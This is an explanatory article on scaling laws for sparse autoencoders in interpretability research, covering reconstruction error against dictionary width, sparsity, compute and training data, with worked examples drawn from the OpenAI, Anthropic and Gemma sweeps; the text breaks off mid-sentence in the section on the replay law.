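# Scaling laws for sparse autoencoder loss and feature recovery

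## What a sparse autoencoder is and what is measured as it grows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network, the subject model, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks by their internal workings, use SAEs to find parts of a language model that people can understand. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found separate directions in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that are active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm, and errors in code.

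Several laboratories have trained SAEs of very different sizes on the same model and fitted curves called scaling laws to their reconstruction error. The error falls as the dictionary grows, and in some fits it levels off above zero. Researchers disagree about whether this plateau exists because no sparse sum can capture some part of the activations, or because of the training runs and the way people fit the curves.

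### Activations as sums of directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Most SAE work concerns the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The residual stream is a vector of fixed length d, 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, to which each component of the model adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

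h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the vector that represents the input token. Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention module, which moves information between tokens, and MLP_k is the output of its feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Since the stream is a running total, a vector taken partway through the model contains what the earlier layers have added, which later layers can use.

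The individual numbers in such a vector rarely mean anything on their own. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept instead corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space, and the length of the activation along that direction gives the concept's strength. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model uses many more of these directions than it has dimensions, which is possible because a high-dimensional space can hold a great many almost perpendicular directions. If both hypotheses hold and only a few concepts are present on any one token, then an activation can be interpreted by finding the full set of directions and identifying the few that are active on that token.

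Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues treat linear representation as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, including feature manifolds, which are features that lie along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. A *feature* is a piece of structure in the subject model, while a *latent* is one hidden unit of the SAE, with its own direction. Researchers have to check whether a given latent matches a feature.

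### Encoder, decoder and training loss

The idea of writing a signal as a sparse sum of dictionary entries is older than its use on language models. Classical methods search for the best combination separately for every vector, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder that computes the combination in one step. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, work done at OpenAI, the network is

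z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The input x is an activation vector of d numbers, and z is a list of n latent activations, most of which the function σ sets to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent. The output x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The vectors b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets.

In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and σ keeps only the largest of the encoder's products. For the activation (3, 4), the products are 3, 4 and 5, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. For the activation (7, 1), the products are 7, 1 and 5, so the reconstruction is (7, 0) and the squared error is 1.

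The original SAEs for language models minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by the coefficient λ. The two terms conflict because, for a given training method and dictionary size, one typically cannot make the latent activations sparser without making the reconstruction worse (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*).

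Four ways of enforcing sparsity recur in the scaling literature. The L1 penalty, used with the ReLU function that sets negative values to zero, penalizes the size of every active latent, so it shrinks even the latents needed for the reconstruction. TopK, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the k largest latents on each token and needs no penalty. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens use a single latent and others more than 80. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero, and penalizes the number of active latents directly.

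### The quantities that researchers track

Width, written n, is the number of latents in the dictionary. The toy dictionary has width 3. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 on Claude 3 Sonnet.

A latent is dead if it has not activated over a long sample, which both Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. In the toy case, the direction (0, 1) did not activate on either token, and it would count as dead if it stayed inactive for 10 million more. Width includes dead latents unless an author specifies alive width, and the difference can be large. About 65% of the latents in the widest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were dead, leaving an alive width of roughly 12 million.

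Sparsity is the number of latents active on a token. TopK fixes this number at k. For the other methods, researchers report the average over tokens, called L0. If three tokens use 20, 30 and 46 latents, L0 is 32, which is about one in a thousand of the latents in a dictionary of 32,768.

Raw squared error is hard to compare between layers or models because later layers tend to have larger activations, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability (2026)* points out. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial predictor that always outputs the mean activation, which gives the normalized MSE. The mean of the two toy activations, (3, 4) and (7, 1), is (5, 2.5). Each lies at a squared distance of 6.25 from it, so the trivial predictor's total error is 12.5. The SAE's total error is 0 + 1 = 1, so its normalized MSE is 1/12.5 = 0.08. Explained variance (EV) is one minus the normalized MSE,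 here 0.92. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so their normalized MSE was at most 0.35.

Normalized errors from different laboratories are not fully comparable. Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to the same length before computing the error, so each token counts equally. Anthropic scales the whole dataset by one constant, so tokens with longer vectors count for more.

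A reconstruction can have low squared error and still lose information the subject model uses. To test this, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and record its prediction loss, called the spliced-in loss. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 12 with the activation set to zero. The reconstruction then increases the loss by 0.2. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, reports the fraction of loss recovered, which here is (2.2 − 12)/(2.0 − 12) = 0.98. Zeroing the residual stream increases the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores high on this measure.

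Real numbers from a small model show how these measures move together. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer and changed only the L1 coefficient:

| λ | L0 | Normalized MSE | Fraction of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

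At the same width, the error varies by a factor of more than two and a half depending on sparsity, so an error figure means little unless the sparsity is also given. Matching sparsity is difficult under an L1 penalty. Conerly and colleagues saw cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the MSE by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. TopK avoids this problem because the researcher sets k in advance.

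### A power law with a floor

The method for describing how error falls with size came from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes and found that prediction loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. The trend held over six orders of magnitude, though they noted that the loss would have to flatten eventually. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) extended the work to images, video and mathematics and added a constant to the formula, which they called the irreducible loss. They called the part that shrinks the reducible loss. For images of 8 × 8 pixels, they fitted a constant of 3.12 and an exponent of 0.24. For language, they could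 not meaningfully estimate the constant even with the largest models of the time.

In 2024 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same approach to SAEs, sweeping the number of latents and the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues then fitted normalized MSE at fixed sparsity. For width, the general form is

L(n) = A·n^(−a) + B

where a is the width exponent, B is the floor and A sets the overall scale. On axes that are both logarithmic, a power law with B = 0 is a straight line with slope −a. With a positive floor the curve starts close to such a line and bends toward the horizontal at height B. Its slope at any point is −a(1 − B/L), so by the time the error has come down to twice the floor, the curve is half as steep as the exponent alone would make it.

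The exponent gives the price of progress. At a = 0.25, halving the reducible error takes 16 times as many latents; at a = 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. The floor is the error that the curve approaches at infinite width with sparsity held fixed. Nobody measures it directly. It is an extrapolation, and a short sweep constrains it poorly, as an invented example with A = 4, a = 0.25 and B = 0.10 shows:

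| Width | Error with the floor of 0.10 | Floorless power law through the first two points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 160,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2,560,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 40,960,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The two smaller SAEs alone are not enough to tell the curves apart, because a scaling law with no floor and an exponent of about 0.18 fits those points as well as the true law does. The curves diverge clearly only at widths that take a lot of compute to train.

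The floor also means something different for an SAE than for a language model. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect language model has some loss left, and Henighan and colleagues interpret their constant as an estimate of that unpredictability. An SAE's input is the same vector it has to output, so an arbitrarily large SAE can reproduce it perfectly. Gao and colleagues therefore initially expected no floor, but they added the term because it made their fits substantially better. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly with width for less structured components, with pure noise as the extreme case. If so, the fitted constant need not be a true limit, because an error that falls slowly enough looks flat over any practical range of widths.

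### Why a lower error is not the goal

Gao and colleagues point out that the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity degenerates as the number of latents goes to infinity. An infinite dictionary can have a latent pointing in the direction of every possible activation. The encoder can then reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active latent, the greatest possible sparsity, by setting that latent's strength to the length of the vector. But two activations that share a concept would generally get unrelated latents, so the latents would be no easier to understand than the activations themselves.

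A one-latent code that brought every possible 768-dimensional vector within 10% squared error would need more than 10³⁸³ directions, far too many to build. Real activations occupy far less of the space, but a milder form of the same effect is present at ordinary widths. Identifying one latent takes 15 bits in a dictionary of 32,768 and 24 bits in a dictionary of 16.8 million, so each active latent in the wider dictionary carries more information about the input. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of MSE across widths unfair because some of the improvement comes from the looser bottleneck, whether or not the new latents correspond to anything in the subject model.

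Error also becomes uninformative at the other end of the sparsity range, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. Gao and colleagues restrict their scaling law to small k.

Researchers still track reconstruction error partly because they can measure it reliably. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* reports the ratio of each SAEBench score's variation between SAE designs to its variation between checkpoints of one training run. Across four designs, this ratio is 14.2 for MSE and explained variance, compared with 4.2 for a standard test of whether a single latent picks out a known concept. But Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that improvements in error and sparsity did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. Templeton and colleagues call the training loss "only a proxy" for interpretable features that explain the subject model's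 behavior.

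## Training sweeps over width and sparsity

The most direct way to find out how reconstruction error depends on dictionary size is to train many SAEs on the same activations, changing only the width n and the number of active latents k. Later studies mostly compare their results with a sweep that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models of increasing size, up to GPT-4, that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup.

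### How the OpenAI sweep worked

The activations came from a layer five sixths of the way through each GPT-4-series model, and from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through. A layer near the end should contain many features, but the last layers specialize in predicting the next token. SAEs trained on the last layer of GPT-2 small were qualitatively worse in early trials.

The subject models process text in contexts of only 64 tokens. This probably makes the errors lower than on longer passages, because tokens later in a context are harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues suggest that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. They also suspect that 64 tokens are too few for GPT-4's most interesting behavior to appear.

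They used TopK SAEs and trained each one to convergence, meaning until its error had stopped improving to within a small tolerance. If training stops early, the error depends on the training budget as well as the width, and wide dictionaries take longer to converge. (They also fitted a separate law for the lowest error at a given compute budget.)

The learning rate has to change with width too. In learning-rate sweeps at six widths from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the largest rate that converged shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary 16 times as wide therefore needs a quarter of the learning rate. Using one rate for all widths could have left the widest dictionaries with extra error and bent the scaling curve for reasons unrelated to the activations. Batch size mattered much less. On GPT-2 small, runs with different batch sizes converged to the same error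 once the other settings were right.

### The joint law

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a single formula to a grid of widths and sparsities, with k from 32 to 512:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βk ln k + βn ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the normalized MSE at convergence. The first exponential is the reducible error and the second is the floor.

| Coefficient | Value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
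| α | −0.50 | Overall scale of the reducible error |
| βk | 0.26 | Effect of k on the reducible error, before the interaction with width |
| βn | −0.017 | Effect of width on the reducible error, before the interaction with k |
| γ | −0.042 | How much the effect of width grows with k |
| ζ | −1.32 | Overall scale of the floor |
| η | −0.085 | How the floor changes with k |

Collecting the powers of n turns this into the form A·n^(−a) + B, in which all three quantities depend on k:

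a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

A(k) = 0.607 × k^0.26

B(k) = 0.267 × k^(−0.085)

Because γ is negative, the width exponent a(k) grows with k. Almost all of the exponent comes from this interaction, since βn alone would give only 0.017. Gao and colleagues do not derive the effect, but counting bits makes it plausible. Doubling the width adds one bit to the identity of each active latent, so the code for each token gains k bits of capacity.

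βk gives the effect of k only at n = 1, where ln n is zero. At other widths, the reducible error scales as k to the power 0.26 − 0.042 ln n, which is negative for any dictionary with more than about 490 latents. Above that width, more active latents improve the reconstruction even though βk is positive. At 32,768 latents the exponent is −0.18, so doubling k cuts the reducible error by about 12%.

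Because η is negative, the floor also falls as k rises, but doubling k lowers it by only about 6%. Halving the floor would take roughly 3,500 times as many active latents, far outside the range of the fit.

### The law at k = 32

At k = 32, ln k is 3.466, and the three quantities are

a = 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.466 = 0.163

A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = 1.49

B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = 0.199

Quadrupling the width from 2^15 = 32,768 to 2^17 = 131,072 latents lowers the reducible error from 0.276 to 0.220 and the total error from 0.474 to 0.419, rounding only at the end. The total falls by 12%. Without the floor, an exponent of 0.163 would give a 20% reduction.

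The same arithmetic for other sparsities gives the following table. The last column is an extrapolation.

| k | Exponent | Floor | Error at 2^15 latents | Error at 2^17 latents | Error at 2^24 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.474 | 0.419 | 0.299 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.431 | 0.374 | 0.261 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.393 | 0.336 | 0.231 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.358 | 0.302 | 0.207 |

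The published coefficients have only two or three digits, and that rounding alone could shift these errors by about 0.01.

Sparsity and width partly substitute for each other. Going from k = 32 to k = 64 at 32,768 latents lowers the error from 0.474 to 0.431. With k held at 32, the law predicts that reaching the same error takes about 93,000 latents, nearly three times the width. Because the exponent changes with k, halving the reducible error takes about 71 times as many latents at k = 32 and 16 times as many at k = 256.

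At 2^24 latents (16.8 million) and k = 32, the predicted error is 0.299, two thirds of which is the floor. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence. They therefore could not include it in the converged series or use it to test the part of the curve where the floor matters most.

At 2^17 latents, the floor makes up a little under half of the fitted error, and a wider dictionary would reduce the rest. The error falls toward the floor so slowly that the formula requires roughly 180 billion latents to reach 0.221, about 11% above the floor. The only evidence for the floor is therefore a bend in the curve.

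### Why the law needs a small k

The formula cannot hold when k is close to the activation dimension d. A dictionary with 2d latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each coordinate axis, reconstructs any d-dimensional vector exactly with at most d active latents, one for each nonzero coordinate. This dictionary reveals nothing about the subject model because its directions are just the coordinate axes. The fitted formula still has a floor of about 0.12 at k = 10,000, and the floor does not reach zero at any k.

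The formula starts to fail well before k reaches d. An SAE with a large k can learn something like principal components, the directions that explain the most variance overall, and keep them active on most tokens. To detect these dense solutions, Gao and colleagues measured the firing rates of the d most frequently active latents. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, dense solutions began to appear around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512. Many of the trends between k and error bent at the same point, and at k = 512 the error became much less sensitive to width. The SAE is no longer sparse there, so this insensitivity is not evidence of a floor on the error set by the activations.

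### Steeper slopes with TopK than with ReLU

The width exponent also depends on the SAE's activation function. Gao and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty at an L0 of 128, interpolating between runs for designs that cannot set L0 exactly. TopK's error fell more steeply with width, so its advantage over ReLU grew. At a width of 32,768, TopK also had a better trade-off between error and sparsity than ReLU and ProLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. Its trade-off was about as good as that of Gated SAEs, which decide separately which latents are active and how strongly.

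The gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs is hard to attribute to weak baselines. For the GPT-2 small ReLU SAEs, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five L1 coefficients and trained for eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens. The baselines generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs.

One possible cause of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs is shrinkage from the L1 penalty. To measure it, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents on each token, then optimized only the strengths of those latents. The ReLU latents became stronger on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. The TopK latents changed less and in no consistent direction. The adjustment improved the reconstructions of both designs but closed only part of the gap. The rest must come from the directions that the ReLU SAE learned or from its choice of active latents.

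The same activations can give different width exponents under different training methods, so a shallow slope is weak evidence that the activations themselves are hard to describe sparsely, at least until a better method has been tried on them.

### Larger subject models

To test the effect of subject model size, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k fixed at 32 on GPT-4-family models whose pretraining compute ranged from about a millionth of GPT-4's to the full amount. Larger subject models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. They also had worse scaling exponents, so each further doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by less.

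GPT-2 small fits the same pattern, although it is from a different model family and its activations come from a different relative depth. Its exponent is about 0.26, compared with 0.163 for GPT-4 at k = 32. Halving the reducible error would take about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and 71 times as many for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise and found an exponent of about 0.04. At that exponent, halving the error would take more than 30 million times as many latents.

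A natural explanation is that more capable models represent more concepts, so a dictionary of a given width covers a smaller share of them. Gao and colleagues start from a similar hypothesis, that representing GPT-4's state faithfully will require a large number of sparse features. But the experiment kept k fixed, and a larger model may also have more concepts present on each token. If so, 32 latents would be a tighter limit for a larger model, which would make the slope shallower, just as a smaller k does within GPT-4. Sweeps that raise k along with the size of the subject model would help distinguish these explanations.

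### Sweeps on other models

The joint law has had few close replications. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, noted that the published scaling law still rested on a single layer of GPT-4. They fitted a version of it, mostly without a floor term, to 844 previously released JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. About five sixths of the way through each model, the exponent at k = 50 was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 law's 0.181.

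The Gemma exponents of about 0.15 are not directly comparable with the GPT-4 exponent of 0.181, because the GPT-4 formula includes a floor and the Gemma formula does not. The Gemma slopes also mix the effect of width with the effect of training length, since the released SAEs at that depth come in only two widths and their training budgets vary with width. Between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, a straight line on logarithmic axes gives the GPT-4 law a slope of only about 0.10, so by this measure error falls faster with width in the Gemma SAEs. The subject-size result would predict a difference in that direction, but the two Gemma models do not clearly differ from each other in the same way.

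In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs of several widths on GPT-2 small, using the same layer as the OpenAI sweep and the same k of 32. They trained every SAE on 820 million tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues trained wider SAEs for longer. They mainly aimed to compare ordinary TopK SAEs with Switch SAEs, which divide the dictionary among several small SAEs called experts. A small router network sends each activation to one expert, so the encoder computes only a fraction of the latents.

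Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. Mudide and colleagues attribute this to duplication. Because each activation goes to only one expert, several experts may have to learn the same direction. They found that 5 to 10% of latents in Switch SAEs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent, compared with none in TopK SAEs. Switch SAEs had higher error at equal width, but their error fell faster as width grew. Two dictionaries with the same width n can contain different numbers of distinct directions, so comparing designs by width alone can be misleading.

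Power laws also appear outside the residual stream of language models. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, in which a single vector of 1,536 numbers represents a whole document. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model produced the embeddings from the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. For each k, they fitted a power law without a floor across five widths from 3,072 to 12,288.

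| k | Exponent, astrophysics | Exponent, machine learning | Exponent, GPT-4 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | outside the fitted range |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.163 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.192 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.221 |

The exponents for machine learning rise steadily with k, as γ predicts. The astrophysics exponents rise up to k = 64 and then fall. Individual runs are noisy. At k = 128, the astrophysics SAE with 6,144 latents had a slightly higher error than the one with 4,608 (0.1048 against 0.1033).

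These fits provide little evidence about a floor because the widths span only a factor of four. The datasets are also small. O'Neill and colleagues trained for about 13,200 steps on batches of 1,024 abstracts, or roughly 50 passes through the astrophysics set and 88 through the machine learning set. Some of the gain from extra latents may therefore come from fitting particular abstracts.

The smallest case is from Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained two-block transformers with 128-dimensional activations on artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English grammar. The reconstruction error of TopK SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents, all trained for the same number of steps, fell as a power of the number of latents.

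A power law appears here even though the subject models only have to represent simple rules, so we can't infer much about how rich the activations are from a power law alone. A power law also doesn't guarantee good SAEs. Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how often the model still produced valid strings. With TopK SAEs on the arithmetic language, it did so 99.88% of the time on average with no normalization, and 0% when both the input and the reconstruction were normalized.

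## Training sweeps over compute and data

Gao and colleagues fit their width law to SAEs trained until the error stopped improving. Training a wide dictionary that long takes more compute than most projects have, so researchers usually have to divide limited compute between more latents and more training data. How they divide it affects the error at every width, and therefore the shape of any scaling curve.

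### Why cost grows as width times tokens

For each token, the encoder multiplies an activation vector of d numbers by a matrix with n rows, one per latent. That takes about 2nd arithmetic operations. A training step includes five more calculations of about the same size: the decoder's pass and four gradients. By the formula that Mudide and colleagues use, training a TopK SAE on T tokens costs roughly

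cost = 12 × n × d × T

An SAE with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, where d is 768, takes about 1.2 billion operations per token, or 10^18 operations for 820 million tokens. Doubling either the width or the number of tokens doubles the total operations.

Sparsity reduces training compute by a constant factor. Only k latents are active on each token, so the decoder pass and the gradient computation can skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote special code to do this, which in theory cuts compute by up to a factor of six. The encoder still has to compute all n products to find the k largest, so compute remains proportional to width times tokens. In their runs, the encoder took much of the compute, and storing its n outputs for every token took much of the memory.

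The formula leaves out the cost of running the subject model to produce the activations, which can exceed the cost of training the SAE.

### The lowest loss for a fixed budget

One way to choose an SAE's width and training length is to find the combination that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of operations, whether or not the SAE has converged. Repeating the search at larger compute budgets gives a curve of best loss against compute. Language model developers choose model sizes this way.

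In their 2024 sweep, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic varied the number of latents and training steps for autoencoders trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed. Their loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, and other weightings gave qualitatively similar results. Because losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable, they chose the coefficient by checking which value gave the most useful features. They warned that tuning the learning rate together with the number of latents and training steps might change the trends, and that the link between loss and useful features might not hold at scale.

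Templeton and colleagues ran the same analysis on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained each SAE in a single pass over its data, so more steps meant more data. Over the range they tested, the best loss fell approximately as a power of compute. The best width and the best number of steps both grew approximately as powers of compute, with width growing somewhat faster, though they noted that this difference might change at larger budgets.

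To illustrate "somewhat faster", suppose the best width grows as compute to the power 0.55 (an invented figure). The number of steps must then grow as compute to the power 0.45, because compute is proportional to width times steps. With 100 times as much compute, there would be 12.6 times as many latents and 7.9 times as many steps, so each latent would get about 37% less data.

The sweep used one learning rate throughout. Templeton and colleagues then tuned the learning rate at several compute budgets, using the best width and number of steps for each. The best rate fell approximately as a power of compute, and they extrapolated this trend to the larger runs. For the SAE with 33.5 million latents, they set the number of steps from the scaling analysis and tried a narrow range of learning rates around the extrapolated value. Choosing these settings to minimize loss did not prevent dead latents,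 which made up about 65% of that SAE's dictionary.

The loss in Anthropic's curve includes the sparsity penalty, so the curve's slope is not the exponent relating reconstruction error to width. Anthropic also did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, which outsiders would need to convert the trends into operation counts.

OpenAI's curve is easier to use because it gives the normalized MSE alone. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

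L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The smallest SAEs lie off the trend. The formula gives these errors:

| C | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Gao and colleagues' runs cover roughly the first three rows, and the other two are extrapolations.

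With an exponent of 0.084, halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times the compute. If training starts at a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the first halving would take about 0.04% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The second would take about one and a half times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the error would still be 0.14.

The floor of 0.09 is lower than the one in OpenAI's width law, which is between 0.16 and 0.20 over its whole fitted range of k from 32 to 512. Both floors estimate the unexplainable share of the same subject model's activations, and both fits come from OpenAI. The two laws should approach the same floor at the same sparsity, because with unlimited compute an SAE could be both extremely wide and fully converged. The compute formula contains no k, however, so the compute-optimal runs may have used a sparsity outside the range of the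 width law. Otherwise, at least one of the extrapolations is well off.

Gao and colleagues call the compute-optimal approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs because people use an SAE for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of training them, whereas a language model's loss measures the predictions people use it for. They also object that a wider dictionary has a looser bottleneck, but this applies to any comparison across widths, including between SAEs trained to convergence. Training to convergence does rule out the possibility that a latent looks poor only because its training stopped early.

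### Training to convergence

Training to convergence gives the best reconstruction a training method can reach at a given width, regardless of compute. Gao and colleagues would ideally train for a number of tokens between the compute-optimal budget and the number needed for convergence.

The best learning rate for training to convergence is about four times smaller than the best rate for a fixed compute budget. Batch size and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, affect the compute-optimal loss much more than the converged loss. Curves of loss against compute therefore depend more on how well training is tuned than curves of converged loss do.

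In OpenAI's learning-rate sweep over widths from 2,048 to 65,536, autoencoders took 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on width and learning rate. The number of tokens needed grew approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the width. These fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the learning-rate sweeps were coarse and the number of tokens depends on the learning rate.

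Since training compute is width times tokens, the compute needed to train an SAE to convergence on GPT-4 grows as n^1.65, where n is the width. Doubling the width multiplies the tokens by 1.57 and the compute by about 3.1, but at k = 32 it lowers the reducible error by only about 11%. Halving the reducible error takes a 71-fold increase in width and about 1,100 times the compute at k = 32, and a 16-fold increase in width and about 97 times the compute at k = 256.

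These factors are smaller than the 3,800 from the compute law, partly because the two laws have different floors. With a lower floor, more of the remaining error counts as reducible, and the exponent that describes it is shallower.

The number of training tokens T cannot keep growing more slowly than the number of latents n forever. Only the k latents active on a token learn from its reconstruction error, so an average latent learns from kT/n tokens. If T grows as n^0.65, this number shrinks as n^(−0.35). Going from 32,768 latents to 16.8 million would leave each latent with about a ninth as many tokens to learn from. At large enough widths the number would approach zero, and latents would fail to learn a direction because they never activate.

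Gao and colleagues note that, with their weight initialization, a TopK SAE of infinite width reconstructs perfectly before training, because some random direction lies close to any activation. This would allow the exponent to stay slightly below 1, but the effect grows so slowly with width that they don't expect it to matter at realistic sizes.

If the exponent still applied at 16.8 million latents, an SAE of that width would need about 58 times as many tokens and nearly 30,000 times as much compute as one with 32,768 latents. This makes it less surprising that OpenAI did not have enough compute to train its widest SAE to convergence, even though it used 40 billion tokens.

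### Fresh activations and replayed ones

The number of training tokens reflects both how many different activations the SAE sees and how many updates it receives. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated these in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* by storing a limited set of activations, the buffer, and training on it repeatedly.

Replay cannot supply a feature that is missing from the buffer. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens and the tokens are independent, a buffer of U activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, the probability is about 14% with a buffer of 20 million and about one in nine million with a buffer of 160 million. Tokens from the same text are correlated, so Koriagin and colleagues use the formula only as motivation.

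They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using web text from FineWeb. Each SAE had an average of 32 active latents per token. The grid combined four widths (16k, 32k, 64k and 128k latents), three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens) and eight buffer sizes, from 1/128 of the budget to the whole budget. Training therefore made 128 passes over the smallest buffers and one pass over the largest.

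At a fixed budget, a larger buffer helped a great deal at first. With 16k latents and 128 million training tokens, EV rose from 0.580 with a buffer of 1 million activations to 0.639 with no replay. The curves then flattened. Koriagin and colleagues define saturation as the smallest tested buffer whose EV is within 0.005 of the best on its curve, and they report it together with the next larger buffer:

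| Latents | Budget of 128M tokens | Budget of 640M tokens | Budget of 1.28B tokens | Best EV at 1.28B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8–16M | 20–40M | 20–40M | 0.653 |
| 32k | 16–32M | 40–80M | 40–80M | 0.681 |
| 64k | 16–32M | 80–160M | 80–160M | 0.703 |
| 128k | 16–32M | 80–160M | 160–320M | 0.720 |

Once the token budget is large enough for the dictionary, increasing it further barely changes the saturation point. For the three narrower widths, doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens left the buffer size at saturation unchanged. The 128k dictionary still improved with the larger budget, so its EV of 0.711 at 640 million tokens probably reflects incomplete training.

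At the largest budget, the saturation point doubles with each doubling of width, or about 1,200 different activations per latent. This looks faster than the n^0.65 growth in OpenAI's tokens to convergence, but the grid is too coarse to show a conflict. Each buffer is twice the size of the previous one, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between the smallest buffer that qualified and the one below it. An eightfold increase in width therefore raised the threshold by a factor of 4 to 16, giving an exponent between 0.67 and 1.33.

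### The replay law

Koriagin and colleagues summarized the grid with a formula adapted from research on training language models with limited text. If R is the number of extra passes after the first, the buffer of U activations counts as

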